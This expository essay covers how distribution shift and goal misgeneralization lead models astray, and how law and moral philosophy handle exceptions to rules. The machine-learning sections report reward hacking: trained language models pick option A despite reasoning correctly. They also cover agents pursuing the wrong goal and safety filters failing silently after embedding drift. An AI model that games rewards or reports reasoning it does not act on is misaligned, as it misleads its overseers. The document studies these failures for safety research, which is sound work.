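A model's accuracy can drop because the inputs change, because the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, or both. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much each change contributed in five datasets of US census records and traffic data. They trained models on data from one place or year and tested them on data from another, comparing 22 methods in over 86,000 configurations.

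To split each drop, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). Let R_P(x) be a model's average error on cases with input *x* in the old setting P, and R_Q(x) its average error on such cases in the new setting Q. Let S be a distribution over inputs that are common in both. The rise in error is then

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

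The middle term compares the same inputs in the two settings, so it measures the changed relation. The other two measure the changed inputs.

Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of settings. In 87.2% of these, the changed relation accounted for more than half of the drop. (In the paper's introduction, the figure for pairs in which it was the main cause is 80%.) Six of the comparisons show how much its share of the drop varies.

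| Data | Trained on | Tested on | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving home | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 | 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

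The relation between people's characteristics and their income changed most among college graduates in fields such as business and education. A degree and job title associated with an income over $50,000 in California did not indicate the same thing about income in Puerto Rico.

Only the last row compares data over time, and the problem there was mostly a change in the inputs. The study is therefore better evidence about moving a model to a new place than about leaving it in use for years. Liu and colleagues suspect that the relation between inputs and outcomes changes so often in tables because important columns are missing. If so, many of these cases are changes in the mix of unrecorded subgroups. The researchers expect fewer such changes with images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a model needs.

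*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is ill-defined when the old and new inputs don't cover the same range. If a kind of case never occurred in the old setting, there is no old outcome to compare with the new one.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the study. Its August 2025 version covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changed relations were still the most common kind of shift, and methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones.

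The insurance study by Ji and colleagues covers changes over time more broadly, with 1,010 combinations of outcome and year. For each combination, they trained one model on data from the previous year and one on data from the current year, then tested both on current patients. The older model was clearly worse in 9.7% of cases, and nearly two thirds of those were in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. A program that searched for groups of patients on whom the older model did worse found one in 93.0% of cases. These figures cover every kind of shift, so they don't show how often the relation itself changed.

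The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm nationally to estimate each patient's risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, compared its scores from 2016 and 2020, looking at the tenth of patients with the highest risk. The share of these patients who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which corresponds to about 18,288 more false alarms.

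Kolla and colleagues found 19 inputs whose distributions had shifted noticeably, many related to how often people used healthcare. But retraining the algorithm without the inputs they linked to the drift did not reduce it. They did not measure whether the relation between inputs and outcome had changed, though their figures suggest that it had. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both years, while the actual rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. If only the inputs had changed, a well-calibrated model's average prediction should have fallen too. Patients with similar records may have been less likely to go into hospital during the pandemic.

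The lower rate explains most of the extra false alarms. Since the high-risk group is always about a tenth of patients, a fall of that size would by itself reduce the 18.3% to about 14.5%.

In lending, changed inputs seem to matter more than concept drift. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) cites research that identifies changes in the population of borrowers as a key reason credit scores lose accuracy. Its procedure tests for population changes first and attributes only what they don't explain to concept drift. When both contribute to a loss of accuracy, this order may attribute too much of the loss to the population change.

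### Language models and their safety filters

A language model's name is also a kind of category. A business may choose a model because one with that name passed its safety tests, but *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that providers update models without renaming them. Fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can also erode safety training.

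To test whether such changes are measurable, that study created changes of known strength. It fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. The resulting change was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour, so an overall score would have missed it. Small differences are also hard to interpret, because two tests of an unchanged model can disagree. The model gives different answers each time, and the AI judge that grades them makes mistakes.

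An update can also disable a safety filter. Some filters classify a request by its embedding, a list of numbers into which a language model has converted the text. If the provider updates the language model, the same request may produce different numbers, but the filter was trained on the old ones. This is real drift for the filter, even though the request is just as harmful as before. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulates such updates by adding random noise to the embeddings, pushing them all in one direction or rotating them.

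Small changes of this kind can make accuracy collapse while the filter's confidence stays high, according to research cited in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. Even a fall from 95% to 80% accuracy produces no error message, so somebody has to check the filter's decisions against correct answers, which may take days or weeks to arrive. Researchers created the drift in both the fine-tuning and the simulated updates, so these results show how much damage drift can do but not how common it is in deployed systems.

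A filter can also go out of date when neither it nor the language model has changed. Suppose a company's chatbot gets a request to find the open ports on a server. At first the chatbot can only explain how to do this, and the filter correctly labels the request "network administration" and lets it through. Later the company connects the chatbot to a tool that can run the scan. The label is still correct, but letting the request through now means scanning a server that may belong to someone else.

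## Why training can leave a system relying on the label

The chatbot's filter went wrong because its training data held no "network administration" request that was unsafe to let through.

The storage agent could have learned in the same way. Suppose its developers train it on the engineers' past decisions, and in those records every temporary volume was disposable and every permanent volume held live data. The agent would then never see a temporary volume that held live data or a permanent volume that was disposable.

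| | Disposable | Holds live data |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged "temporary" | Many examples, all deleted | No examples |
| Tagged "permanent" | No examples | Many examples, all kept |

An agent that deletes whatever has the "temporary" tag matches these records perfectly. So does an agent that ignores the tag and checks whether the volume is disposable. Training scores a rule *f* by its average loss over the cells of the table:

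L(f) = Σ P(cell) × (loss of f in that cell)

An empty cell has probability zero, so what a rule does there doesn't affect its score. The two agents therefore get the same score, and a million more records of the same kind would not change that.

Two more rules fit the examples, because no example determines the action for an empty cell. One deletes a volume only if it is both tagged "temporary" and disposable, which is probably what the company wants. The other deletes a volume if it is tagged "temporary", disposable, or both. If three yes-or-no features always coincide, six of the eight cells are empty and 64 rules fit. With five such features, more than a billion rules fit.

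In statistical terms, the records don't identify the rule. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines the same condition for goals. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are best for both in every training situation. The paper shows that training in such an environment may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.

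When the training data fit more than one rule, other factors determine which one the system learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) name the learner's inductive biases, which make it learn some rules more readily than others, and chance, such as a network's random starting weights. A storage agent might learn to rely on the tag because it is one word in a fixed place, while checking whether a volume is in use requires combining several logs.

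Machine-learning researchers have two related terms for this. "Underspecification" means that many rules fit the training data equally well, so developers have to supply further information to get the one they want. "Shortcut learning" means that a network learns to use an easy cue that won't be reliable elsewhere, as the chest X-ray models did with drains.

A system can learn to rely on the label even when training includes some cases where the label misleads. If one in 1,000 volumes tagged as temporary holds live data, an agent that relies on the tag is still right 99.9% of the time. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale rewards to run from 0 to 1 and assume that training stops at some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If the cases that distinguish the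 intended goal from a substitute make up no more than ε of training, at least one policy meets this standard but pursues the substitute after deployment.

The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often. Developers can also make rare cases count for more by weighting each mistake by the harm it does instead of just counting mistakes. Even if only one volume in 1,000 is live, the storage agent scores higher on average by sparing it, and it could learn from that difference in training. If training includes no such case, there is no difference to learn from, however serious the harm would be.

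### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of an agent that keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end.

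For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. In training, reaching the end and getting the coin had earned the same reward, and the agent had learned to reach the end.

An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better just because it was better at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

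The training levels already varied in layout and difficulty, but the coin was always at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often. In a maze game where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, they instead widened the area around the corner where the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on location until that area was quite large, presumably because heading for the corner still brought it close to the cheese.

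Another maze experiment shows a learner's bias more directly. The agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line and was then tested in a maze containing a red line and a yellow gem. Its training made neither choice correct, but it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape.

Even two parts of one system can learn different goals from the same training. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials, past the point the critic rated highest. Apparently, the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

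Armstrong and colleagues then tried ACE, a method owned by their company, Aligned AI. ACE used test levels with no reward information to produce two candidate goals, which amounted to "go right" and "get the coin". A person chose between them by looking at two pictures, which supplied the information missing from the training levels. An agent trained on the chosen goal got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Without that choice, an agent that pursued the average of the two goals got the coin in 65.42%.

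The same failure appears in language models. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained ten small and mid-sized models on multiple-choice versions of school maths problems, with the correct answer always at option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the questions right, compared with 82% after training on shuffled options. The preference for A also spread to other subjects. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose A on 72–80% of questions about topics such as biology and management, although that test had only 50 questions.

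The larger Qwen2.5 models resisted and went on solving the problems. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, offer a possible reason. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy *i* has weight wᵢ and training shifts weight towards whatever earns more reward. If policies *i* and *j* both earn the maximum reward r*, and the mixture as a whole earns r̄ on average, their equations give

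d/dt log(wᵢ / wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) × (r* − r̄)

Whichever of the two started ahead increases its lead as long as the mixture still contains something worse. A model that already solves most of the problems may therefore get better at solving them, while a weaker one moves towards A. This can't be the whole explanation, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama was also good at these problems.

### Smiles and smiley faces

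Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* applied this argument to human values before these experiments were done. The researcher Bill Hibbard had proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do, so it would not mistake a smiley face for a smile.

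Yudkowsky replied that skill at telling things apart does not settle which of them belong together. If the training examples are several smiles labelled positive and frowns, cats, boats and cars labelled negative, both "human smile" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit the labels. The machine could learn either concept, depending on how it generalises, but what people want determines which one is correct.

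There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. Each labelled picture eliminates half of the remaining ways. A learner with no bias towards any of them would need a label for every possible picture to identify the right one.

A machine that mistook a smiley face for a human smile would be using the wrong category, but Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect concept of a human smile would not be enough. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix their faces in a permanent smile. The label "smile" would then be correct for every face, but the happiness that used to go with it would be gone.

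Training examples lack answers to questions that the people labelling them had not yet faced. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support was the subject of a long legal dispute. A machine trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not learn from them whether switching off her life support would be murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support.

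Large language models learn from a vast amount of human writing before they are trained on a task, and current models can readily distinguish a sculpture of a smile from a happy person. To that extent, Hibbard's confidence in recognition was justified. But developers still use a limited set of scored examples to shape how a model applies what it has learned, and those examples can have empty cells too.

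### When the concepts themselves come apart

Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers behind ACE, uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when the features that define a goal no longer fit the world as the system now understands it. The 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* illustrates this with the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature. Once physicists describe a gas as moving atoms of different kinds, the old law is only approximately true, and someone has to work out what becomes of its concepts.

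Moral concepts can also split into separate ones. "Honour" once seemed to be a single thing that covered integrity, reputation, rank and chastity. An instruction to act honourably is hard to follow when these conflict.

An agent can also cause the splintering itself. In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI is rewarded for images of smiling people, all of which happen to have the word "happy" written on them. The AI then gains the ability to edit the text, and can write "happy" on a picture of someone miserable. Shah and colleagues produced a similar effect in a game where agents collect apples for reward and pick up shields to protect themselves from monsters. One agent trained only on short games, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer games, it destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Training on longer games fixed the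 problem.

Unlabelled observations can reveal that two features have separated. Armstrong describes a training set of images with one digit above another. Images of two zeros are labelled "zero" and images of two ones are labelled "one". The top digit and the bottom digit both predict the label, but so do hundreds of smaller features, such as the upper left curve of a zero. If the system then sees unlabelled images of a zero above a one, it can narrow the candidates to the top digit and the bottom digit, but it still can't tell which of them people care about.

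In *Value generalisation Theory of Change* and several companion posts, Armstrong (2026) calls for research on this last step. "Value generalisation" is the ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither people nor the AI have met before. Armstrong divides it into three stages: noticing that the usual concepts fail to fit a situation in a way that matters, finding the features that matter, and weighing them to reach a verdict.

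He argues that values are harder to extend than factual concepts. Scientists could test their ideas about heat against experiments, and they could drop the "vital force" of living things once the idea explained nothing. An AI can't drop "suffering" from the instruction to prevent suffering just because the word is no longer useful for prediction, and it can't learn from any experiment how to redefine the term.

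According to Armstrong, current language models are good at weighing considerations but poor at the two earlier stages. As evidence, he gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a disguised version of an old story. In the original story, Plato defines man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes responds by holding up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's prompt, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says that this fellow is small, pale and a bit stupid, and so not a real human. Another listener objects that the fellow fits the definition.

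Claude sided with the objector, arguing that small, pale or slow people are still people. It recognised the likeness to the story of Plato and Diogenes and suggested that the first listener should have used a plucked bird, but it didn't consider that he might already be holding one.

This is weak evidence because it is only one prompt and, as Armstrong acknowledges, "fellow" usually means a person. By McCarthy's bird-cage convention, the prompt should have specified that the fellow was a chicken, so it was reasonable to assume a person by default. Armstrong answers that models will encounter misleading descriptions, some of them deliberate, and need to recognize when to question one.

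Seeing the evidence is not always enough to prevent an error. The models that Mayer and colleagues tested were given the scans and still miscounted fused kidneys, though this may have been partly because they misread the images. Their failure partly answers a commenter who objected that the comparison with people is unfair because Diogenes's audience could see the chicken, while Claude had only a few words.

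Another reply was that language models learn their values from human writing, so those values should extend about as far as people's do, and a model should become uncertain roughly where a person would. That is plausible for the knowledge a model gains from text, but later training can change what the model acts on, as happened with the models that learned to choose option A.

Armstrong also claims more broadly that language models can't infer very far beyond their training data. That is no longer true in general, because models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But a computer can check each attempted proof, and Armstrong says there is no such check for values, so the proofs don't settle his narrower claim about values. He expects engineers to fix each known failure and new ones to keep appearing, and concedes that optimists and sceptics can both read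 the record as support. He is seeking funding for this research, possibly as a company, though he says the case for it doesn't depend on current models lacking the ability to extrapolate.

### Not knowing, or not using what it knows

When a large pretrained model follows the label, it may lack information about the relevant property, or it may have that information and still rely on the label. Shah and colleagues offer a rough way to distinguish these cases. They count a model as capable of a task if a better prompt or a little extra training quickly gets it to do the task well.

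By that standard, the failures on rare anatomy look mostly like a lack of ability, since warning the models about rare variants usually left most of the gap. The medication tests suggest the opposite, because the models usually mentioned the detail they failed to act on.

Mishra and colleagues saw this kind of split develop in models trained with the correct answer always at option A. Some worked a problem out correctly and then chose A anyway, and one explicitly rejected A in its reasoning before selecting it. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, an AI judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of answers, compared with 6% after training on shuffled options. The true rate is uncertain, because a stricter check that looked only at the last number in the reasoning gave 19%.

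After 200 more training steps on shuffled options, the judge found the problem in under 1% of that model's answers. This quick recovery suggests that the model had the ability all along. The 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered less well. In two of its three training runs, it still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a model known to have an ability it did not use. They first taught it to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions marked "Distribution: A" and refused those marked "Distribution: B", and "Bob" did the reverse. The questions were identical apart from these labels. Further training on the A questions alone raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. Accuracy on the B questions fell from 40% to zero because the model had learned to act as Alice, who refused to answer them.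 Since the researchers deliberately trained in the two characters, the result proves that training can suppress an ability in this way but gives little evidence of how often it does.

Sometimes a system has the relevant information but has never learned what it means. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always went in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and collected repeated penalties, even though its inputs included its running reward. The agent had little need to attend to penalties while following the expert, so it may not have learned that they were a reason to stop following.

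The two explanations imply different remedies. If a model lacks the information that temporary volumes can hold live data, documents about storage may help. If it has the information but deletes by tag because tags were enough to get a full score in training, more documents will probably make little difference. It needs practice on temporary volumes that hold live data, where deleting by tag lowers its score.

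## Moral categories and their exceptions

Training a system on unusual cases requires someone to know the right answers. That is easy for storage volumes, since deleting live data is plainly a loss. For categories such as "lie", "promise" or "rule-breaking", people first have to decide which cases are exceptions and why. Lawyers and moral philosophers disagree about how to do this and whether anyone could ever list all the exceptions.

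### Rules and their purposes

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer describes a rule as a generalisation that serves some purpose (*Playing by the Rules*, Schauer, 1991; summarised in the article *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer, 1991). For example, a restaurant puts up a sign reading "No dogs allowed" because dogs tend to annoy the customers. It is easier to tell whether an animal is a dog than whether it will annoy anyone, but the categories "dogs" and "annoying animals" don't match. The rule is over-inclusive, since it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive, since it doesn't keep out bears and pigs.

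A waiter could treat the sign as a rule of thumb and let the guide dog in, because the sign's purpose doesn't apply to it. Or the waiter could treat the wording as a reason in its own right, even when following it doesn't serve that purpose. For Schauer, a rule exists only to the extent that people treat its wording in this second way.

The two kinds of misfit may need different treatment. Someone who turns away the bear extends the rule, and so seems to claim more authority than someone who narrows it to let in the guide dog. Similarly, a police officer who enforces a law against conduct it doesn't mention does something more drastic than one who declines to enforce it in a case it fits badly. Schauer adds that this difference depends on thinking it worse for officials to use power wrongly than to wrongly fail to use it.

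The most famous example of a badly fitting rule comes from Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. A rule forbids vehicles in a public park. It plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart used the example to argue that a rule has a core of clear applications and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. Fuller (1958) replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* with the example of a Second World War truck that some residents want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. He concluded that the words of a rule can never settle a case by themselves.

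It is unclear whether roller skates count as vehicles. The memorial truck clearly does, but it will never move, so the question is whether the usual reasons for keeping vehicles out, such as noise and danger, apply to it. On Schauer's account, the wording can still settle the matter, and the park would have to refuse the memorial even if the result is silly.

A rule that fits its purpose perfectly when it is written may later fit badly in circumstances that nobody had imagined. Philosophers of law call this "open texture". Nobody drafting Hart's rule in 1958, for example, could have considered delivery robots. Open texture is the legal counterpart of McCarthy's qualification problem, and more careful drafting doesn't remove it. It may not arise where the set of cases is closed, as in Schauer's example that all US Supreme Court justices before 1981 were men.

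### Three ways the usual reason can fail

Moral rules lead to the same contradiction as "every bird flies". If lying is always wrong and protecting the innocent is always right, one of these principles must be false when only a lie will protect an innocent person. In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross offered a way to keep both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that Ross considered certain kinds of conduct, such as showing gratitude, always obligatory in one respect. He called these "prima facie duties". A more important duty can override one of them in a given case, and Ross did not think it useful to look for principles without exceptions about what a person should do overall.

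As a simplification (Ross gave no such arithmetic), let *wᵢ* be the weight of feature *i* of an act, positive if it counts for the act and negative if it counts against. The overall case for the act in circumstances *k* is then

V(k) = Σᵢ wᵢ(k)

For Ross, each basic duty always counts in the same direction, so its *w* never changes sign, though another duty can outweigh it. Jonathan Dancy, who has done the most to develop the opposing view, argues for a "holism of reasons", on which a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or count against it. So the label can be right and the usual verdict wrong in three ways, because the feature may be outweighed, carry no weight, or count in the opposite direction.

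Suppose a murderer comes to your door and asks where your friend is hiding. Lying is the right thing to do, but on Ross's view your friend's life outweighs the reason against lying without removing it. That reason's *w* is still negative, although V is positive, so it can still affect what you should do. If you could protect your friend just as well by keeping the door shut and saying nothing, that would be better than lying.

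Suppose a mugger makes a man promise at gunpoint to send $50 next week. A week later, the man is safe and able to send the money. He did make a promise, but in Dancy's view a promise made under duress gives him no reason at all to keep it, so *w* is zero. If he thought the promise had merely been outweighed, he might feel that he owed the mugger an apology or part of the money.

The fact that a statement is a lie may also become a reason to make it. Tsu, in *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, illustrates Dancy's view with a bluffing game in which the players have agreed to deceive one another, and someone who insists on telling the truth spoils the game. Here *w* is positive, and it would be a mistake to look for an honest alternative, though one should look for one at the murderer's door.

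People can disagree about where a case belongs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Lance and Margaret Little treat games of deception as cases where the rule against lying has lost its point, which seems closer to an absent reason than a reversed one. Someone could also classify a promise made at gunpoint as mislabelled, on the grounds that it was never really a promise. As with the "temporary" tag, they would then need to know whether it was binding before they could call it a promise.

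### From holism to particularism

Dancy uses cases like these to defend moral particularism, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on principles. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a Harvard seminar handout, sets out Dancy's later argument for holism. With the step to particularism added, it runs as follows:

1. Reasons for belief are holistic. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.
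2. So are ordinary reasons for action, and reasons in art. A metaphor that works in one poem can be trite in another.
3. It would be strange if moral reasons had a different logic from all other reasons, especially as nobody can say exactly which reasons are the moral ones.
4. So moral reasons are holistic too.
5. A principle such as "lying counts against an act" requires lying to count the same way every time. If reasons are holistic, we have no grounds for expecting this of any feature.
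6. So moral thought can't depend on having a supply of such principles.

The conclusion is only that morality doesn't need features to always count the same way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy allows that some features might do so.

Generalists, who think morality depends on principles, have attacked several of these steps. Some would reject the first, saying that the red appearance is still a reason to believe the thing is red, but that knowing about the drug gives a stronger reason to believe the opposite.

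Others say that Dancy's examples leave out part of the reason. On their view, we are obliged by a promise freely made, and a free promise always counts in favour of keeping it. Dancy answers that there is no guarantee we can stop adding conditions. Each new exception adds another, until the "reason" includes almost every fact about the case and is useless as a guide. According to the handout, it is hard to think of more than three or four conditions for any of Dancy's examples. That seems right about the examples, but the trouble with open texture comes from conditions that nobody has thought of yet.

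Some features do seem to count the same way in every case. It is hard to imagine a case where torturing a baby for fun would count in an act's favour. Rebecca Stangl has argued that vices always count against an act while virtues can count either way, so mercy might make an act worse if it leads to injustice. In *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, Cullity discusses a "weak" particularism on which some features vary and others don't. This fits common judgements better than either extreme, but Cullity points out that its defenders can't support it by claiming that all reasons are holistic. They need another argument for why some features vary.

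Step 5 looks like the weakest, because a principle can include its own exceptions. On one reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the act is otherwise permissible, and counts for nothing if it isn't. This is a principle, yet it is consistent with holism. Dancy responds that if reasons are holistic, any such principle would be a "cosmic accident". Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply that people with good judgement reliably get new cases right, and could hardly do so unless a limited number of features, with a limited number of exceptions, worked in regular ways. Critics doubt that anyone's judgement is reliable in completely new circumstances, which would leave less for the principles to explain.

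Berker (2007) argues that two of particularists' claims together leave them with no coherent notion of a reason. Particularists deny that anyone can list when a feature counts as a reason. They also deny that any finite formula combines the reasons into a verdict, so V isn't a sum or anything else one could write down. Without a general account of what a reason contributes to the verdict, it is unclear what it means for one to "count in favour".

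In Dancy's account, people reason without principles by comparing the case with others, often simpler ones. This helps them see how a feature might matter in the case at hand, without assuming that it must matter in the same way. Courts do something similar, but under stricter constraints.

### Distinguishing a precedent

In common-law systems such as England's, a court must normally follow the earlier decisions of higher courts, even ones it thinks were wrong. But it can "distinguish" an earlier case, declining to follow it because the facts differ in a way that matters. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, Grant Lamond illustrates this with a trust, in which a trustee manages property for somebody else, the beneficiary.

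A trustee wrongly gives some of the property away, and the recipient accepts it in good faith. The court rules that the recipient must give it back, because she received trust property, the transfer was a breach of trust, and she paid nothing for it. These three facts make up the "ratio" of the case, the part that binds later courts. In a later case all three are present again, but this recipient has already used the property as security for a loan. The second court may let her keep it. (The beneficiary can still claim its value from the trustee.)

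The second court can distinguish its case from the first only with a ruling that keeps all three of the original facts, adds to them, and still gives the original result in the original case. It can't rely on the recipient's good faith, because the first recipient also acted in good faith and the first court decided that this wasn't enough. Relying on it now would imply that the first decision was a mistake.

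Lawyers disagree about what binds the second court. If the ratio is a rule, it is odd that a lower court can rewrite it by adding exceptions when it has no power to overrule the higher court. If the principle behind the decision is binding, it is hard to see why the ratio matters so much, or why courts distinguish cases on grounds unrelated to that principle. Lamond has defended a third account, in which the first court weighed the reasons in one particular case and later courts must assume it weighed them correctly. On this account, the fact that the new recipient paid nothing still counts against her, but her loan is a reason that no court has weighed before.

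Judges who think the first decision was wrong could still use any small difference as an excuse not to follow it, for instance that the first trust was set up in writing and the second was only implied. Lamond suggests they should ask whether the difference makes a better case against the earlier result than the original facts did. If implied trusts raise no special issue here, the court has to follow the precedent. Not everyone thinks judges can make such comparisons reliably.

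It can also be unclear how broadly to describe the facts. In one well-known case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable. Later judges have to decide whether that is a precedent about drinks, about things people consume, or about anything that can injure people if its maker is careless. They look for the answer in the first court's reasoning, but they don't always find one there.

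### Why follow a rule that fits badly?

Distinguishing lets people make exceptions, but sometimes it is better if they don't. Schauer considers a police officer who wants to bug a suspect without the court order the law requires. Even if the officer is right that this would stop a dangerous criminal and that none of the usual abuses would follow, Schauer would be reluctant to allow it, because the law has to work for all officers, including those who are just as sure but wrong.

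He compares a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand cases with one that makes ten. The first could be a rule, and the second could be officials who may depart from it. The officials might correct all six of the rule's mistakes but wrongly depart from it in ten of the other 994 cases. They would judge those 994 cases correctly about 99% of the time and still make more mistakes than the rule.

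Schauer says that the comparison should multiply the frequency of mistakes by the harm each one does. With the values from the storage example, the harm from six deletions of live data would be 6,000, while the harm from ten disposable volumes kept by mistake would be 50. In that case, the officials would do far better than the rule, despite making more mistakes.

If officials can't be trusted to make exceptions, it may be right for the officer to break the law and also right for those in charge to punish the officer for it. Schauer calls this the asymmetry of authority. One approach is to penalise every departure from the rules, even those that turn out well. American courts do this when they exclude illegally obtained evidence, however useful it is. But people find it hard to punish someone for doing the right thing, so Schauer also suggests punishing only the departures that turn out badly,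 but very severely. Officials would then break a rule only when they were nearly certain that it would turn out well.

Rules also protect people from their own bias. People deciding whether a promise binds them this time often stand to gain if it doesn't. A principle adopted before there is anything to gain is harder to bend. Dancy's remedy is to look again, as hard as one can, at whether one's case is really so different. Generalists think this is unrealistic, since people who make self-serving exceptions usually believe they are being fair.

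Another common argument for rules is that they make people predictable, which helps them cooperate. Dancy replies that we can often predict what people will do even when they judge case by case. Generalists also weaken this argument when they build exceptions into their principles, because a rule with many exceptions makes behavior harder to predict. Schauer considers predictability a real but overstated advantage.

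Research in other fields has compared simple rules with expert judgement, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of it finds that the rules do better. This includes work on clinical prediction, where researchers can check each prediction against what happened to the patient. Nobody can check a moral exception in that way, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to moral exceptions.

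The drawback of following rules is rigidity, and particularists worry that people who rely on principles will force an unfamiliar case into a familiar category. Schauer thinks American law limits this rigidity by treating its rules as presumptions. A judge follows the rule unless there is a very strong reason not to, and a slightly better result isn't strong enough. The obvious objection is that the judge can't know whether there is such a reason without examining the whole case, which is the work the rule was supposed to save. Schauer tentatively answers that the judge can take a quick look and stop if nothing stands out. That would be enough for the guide dog, whose harness is visible from the door, but it would often miss a promise made under duress, which may look like any other promise until somebody asks how it was made.

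## How language models judge cases that break the usual rule

Researchers have used cases from moral psychology to test whether language models can tell when breaking a rule is justified. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine et al., 2022) uses 148 short stories about three rules: no cutting in line, no interfering with other people's property, and no cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp. The stories differ in who gains from breaking the rule, who suffers, and whether the breach goes against the rule's purpose. People in the US judged whether each breach was acceptable.

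Only about 5% of respondents would let someone whose flight leaves in three hours skip to the front of the line, but 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting. In some of the pool stories, the camp banned cannonballs because splashes would ruin the art beside the pool. In others, it banned them because the noise would distract the children in the art tent. One girl is so small that her cannonballs are never loud, but they still make a big splash. When the ban was meant to protect the art, only 32% would let her jump.

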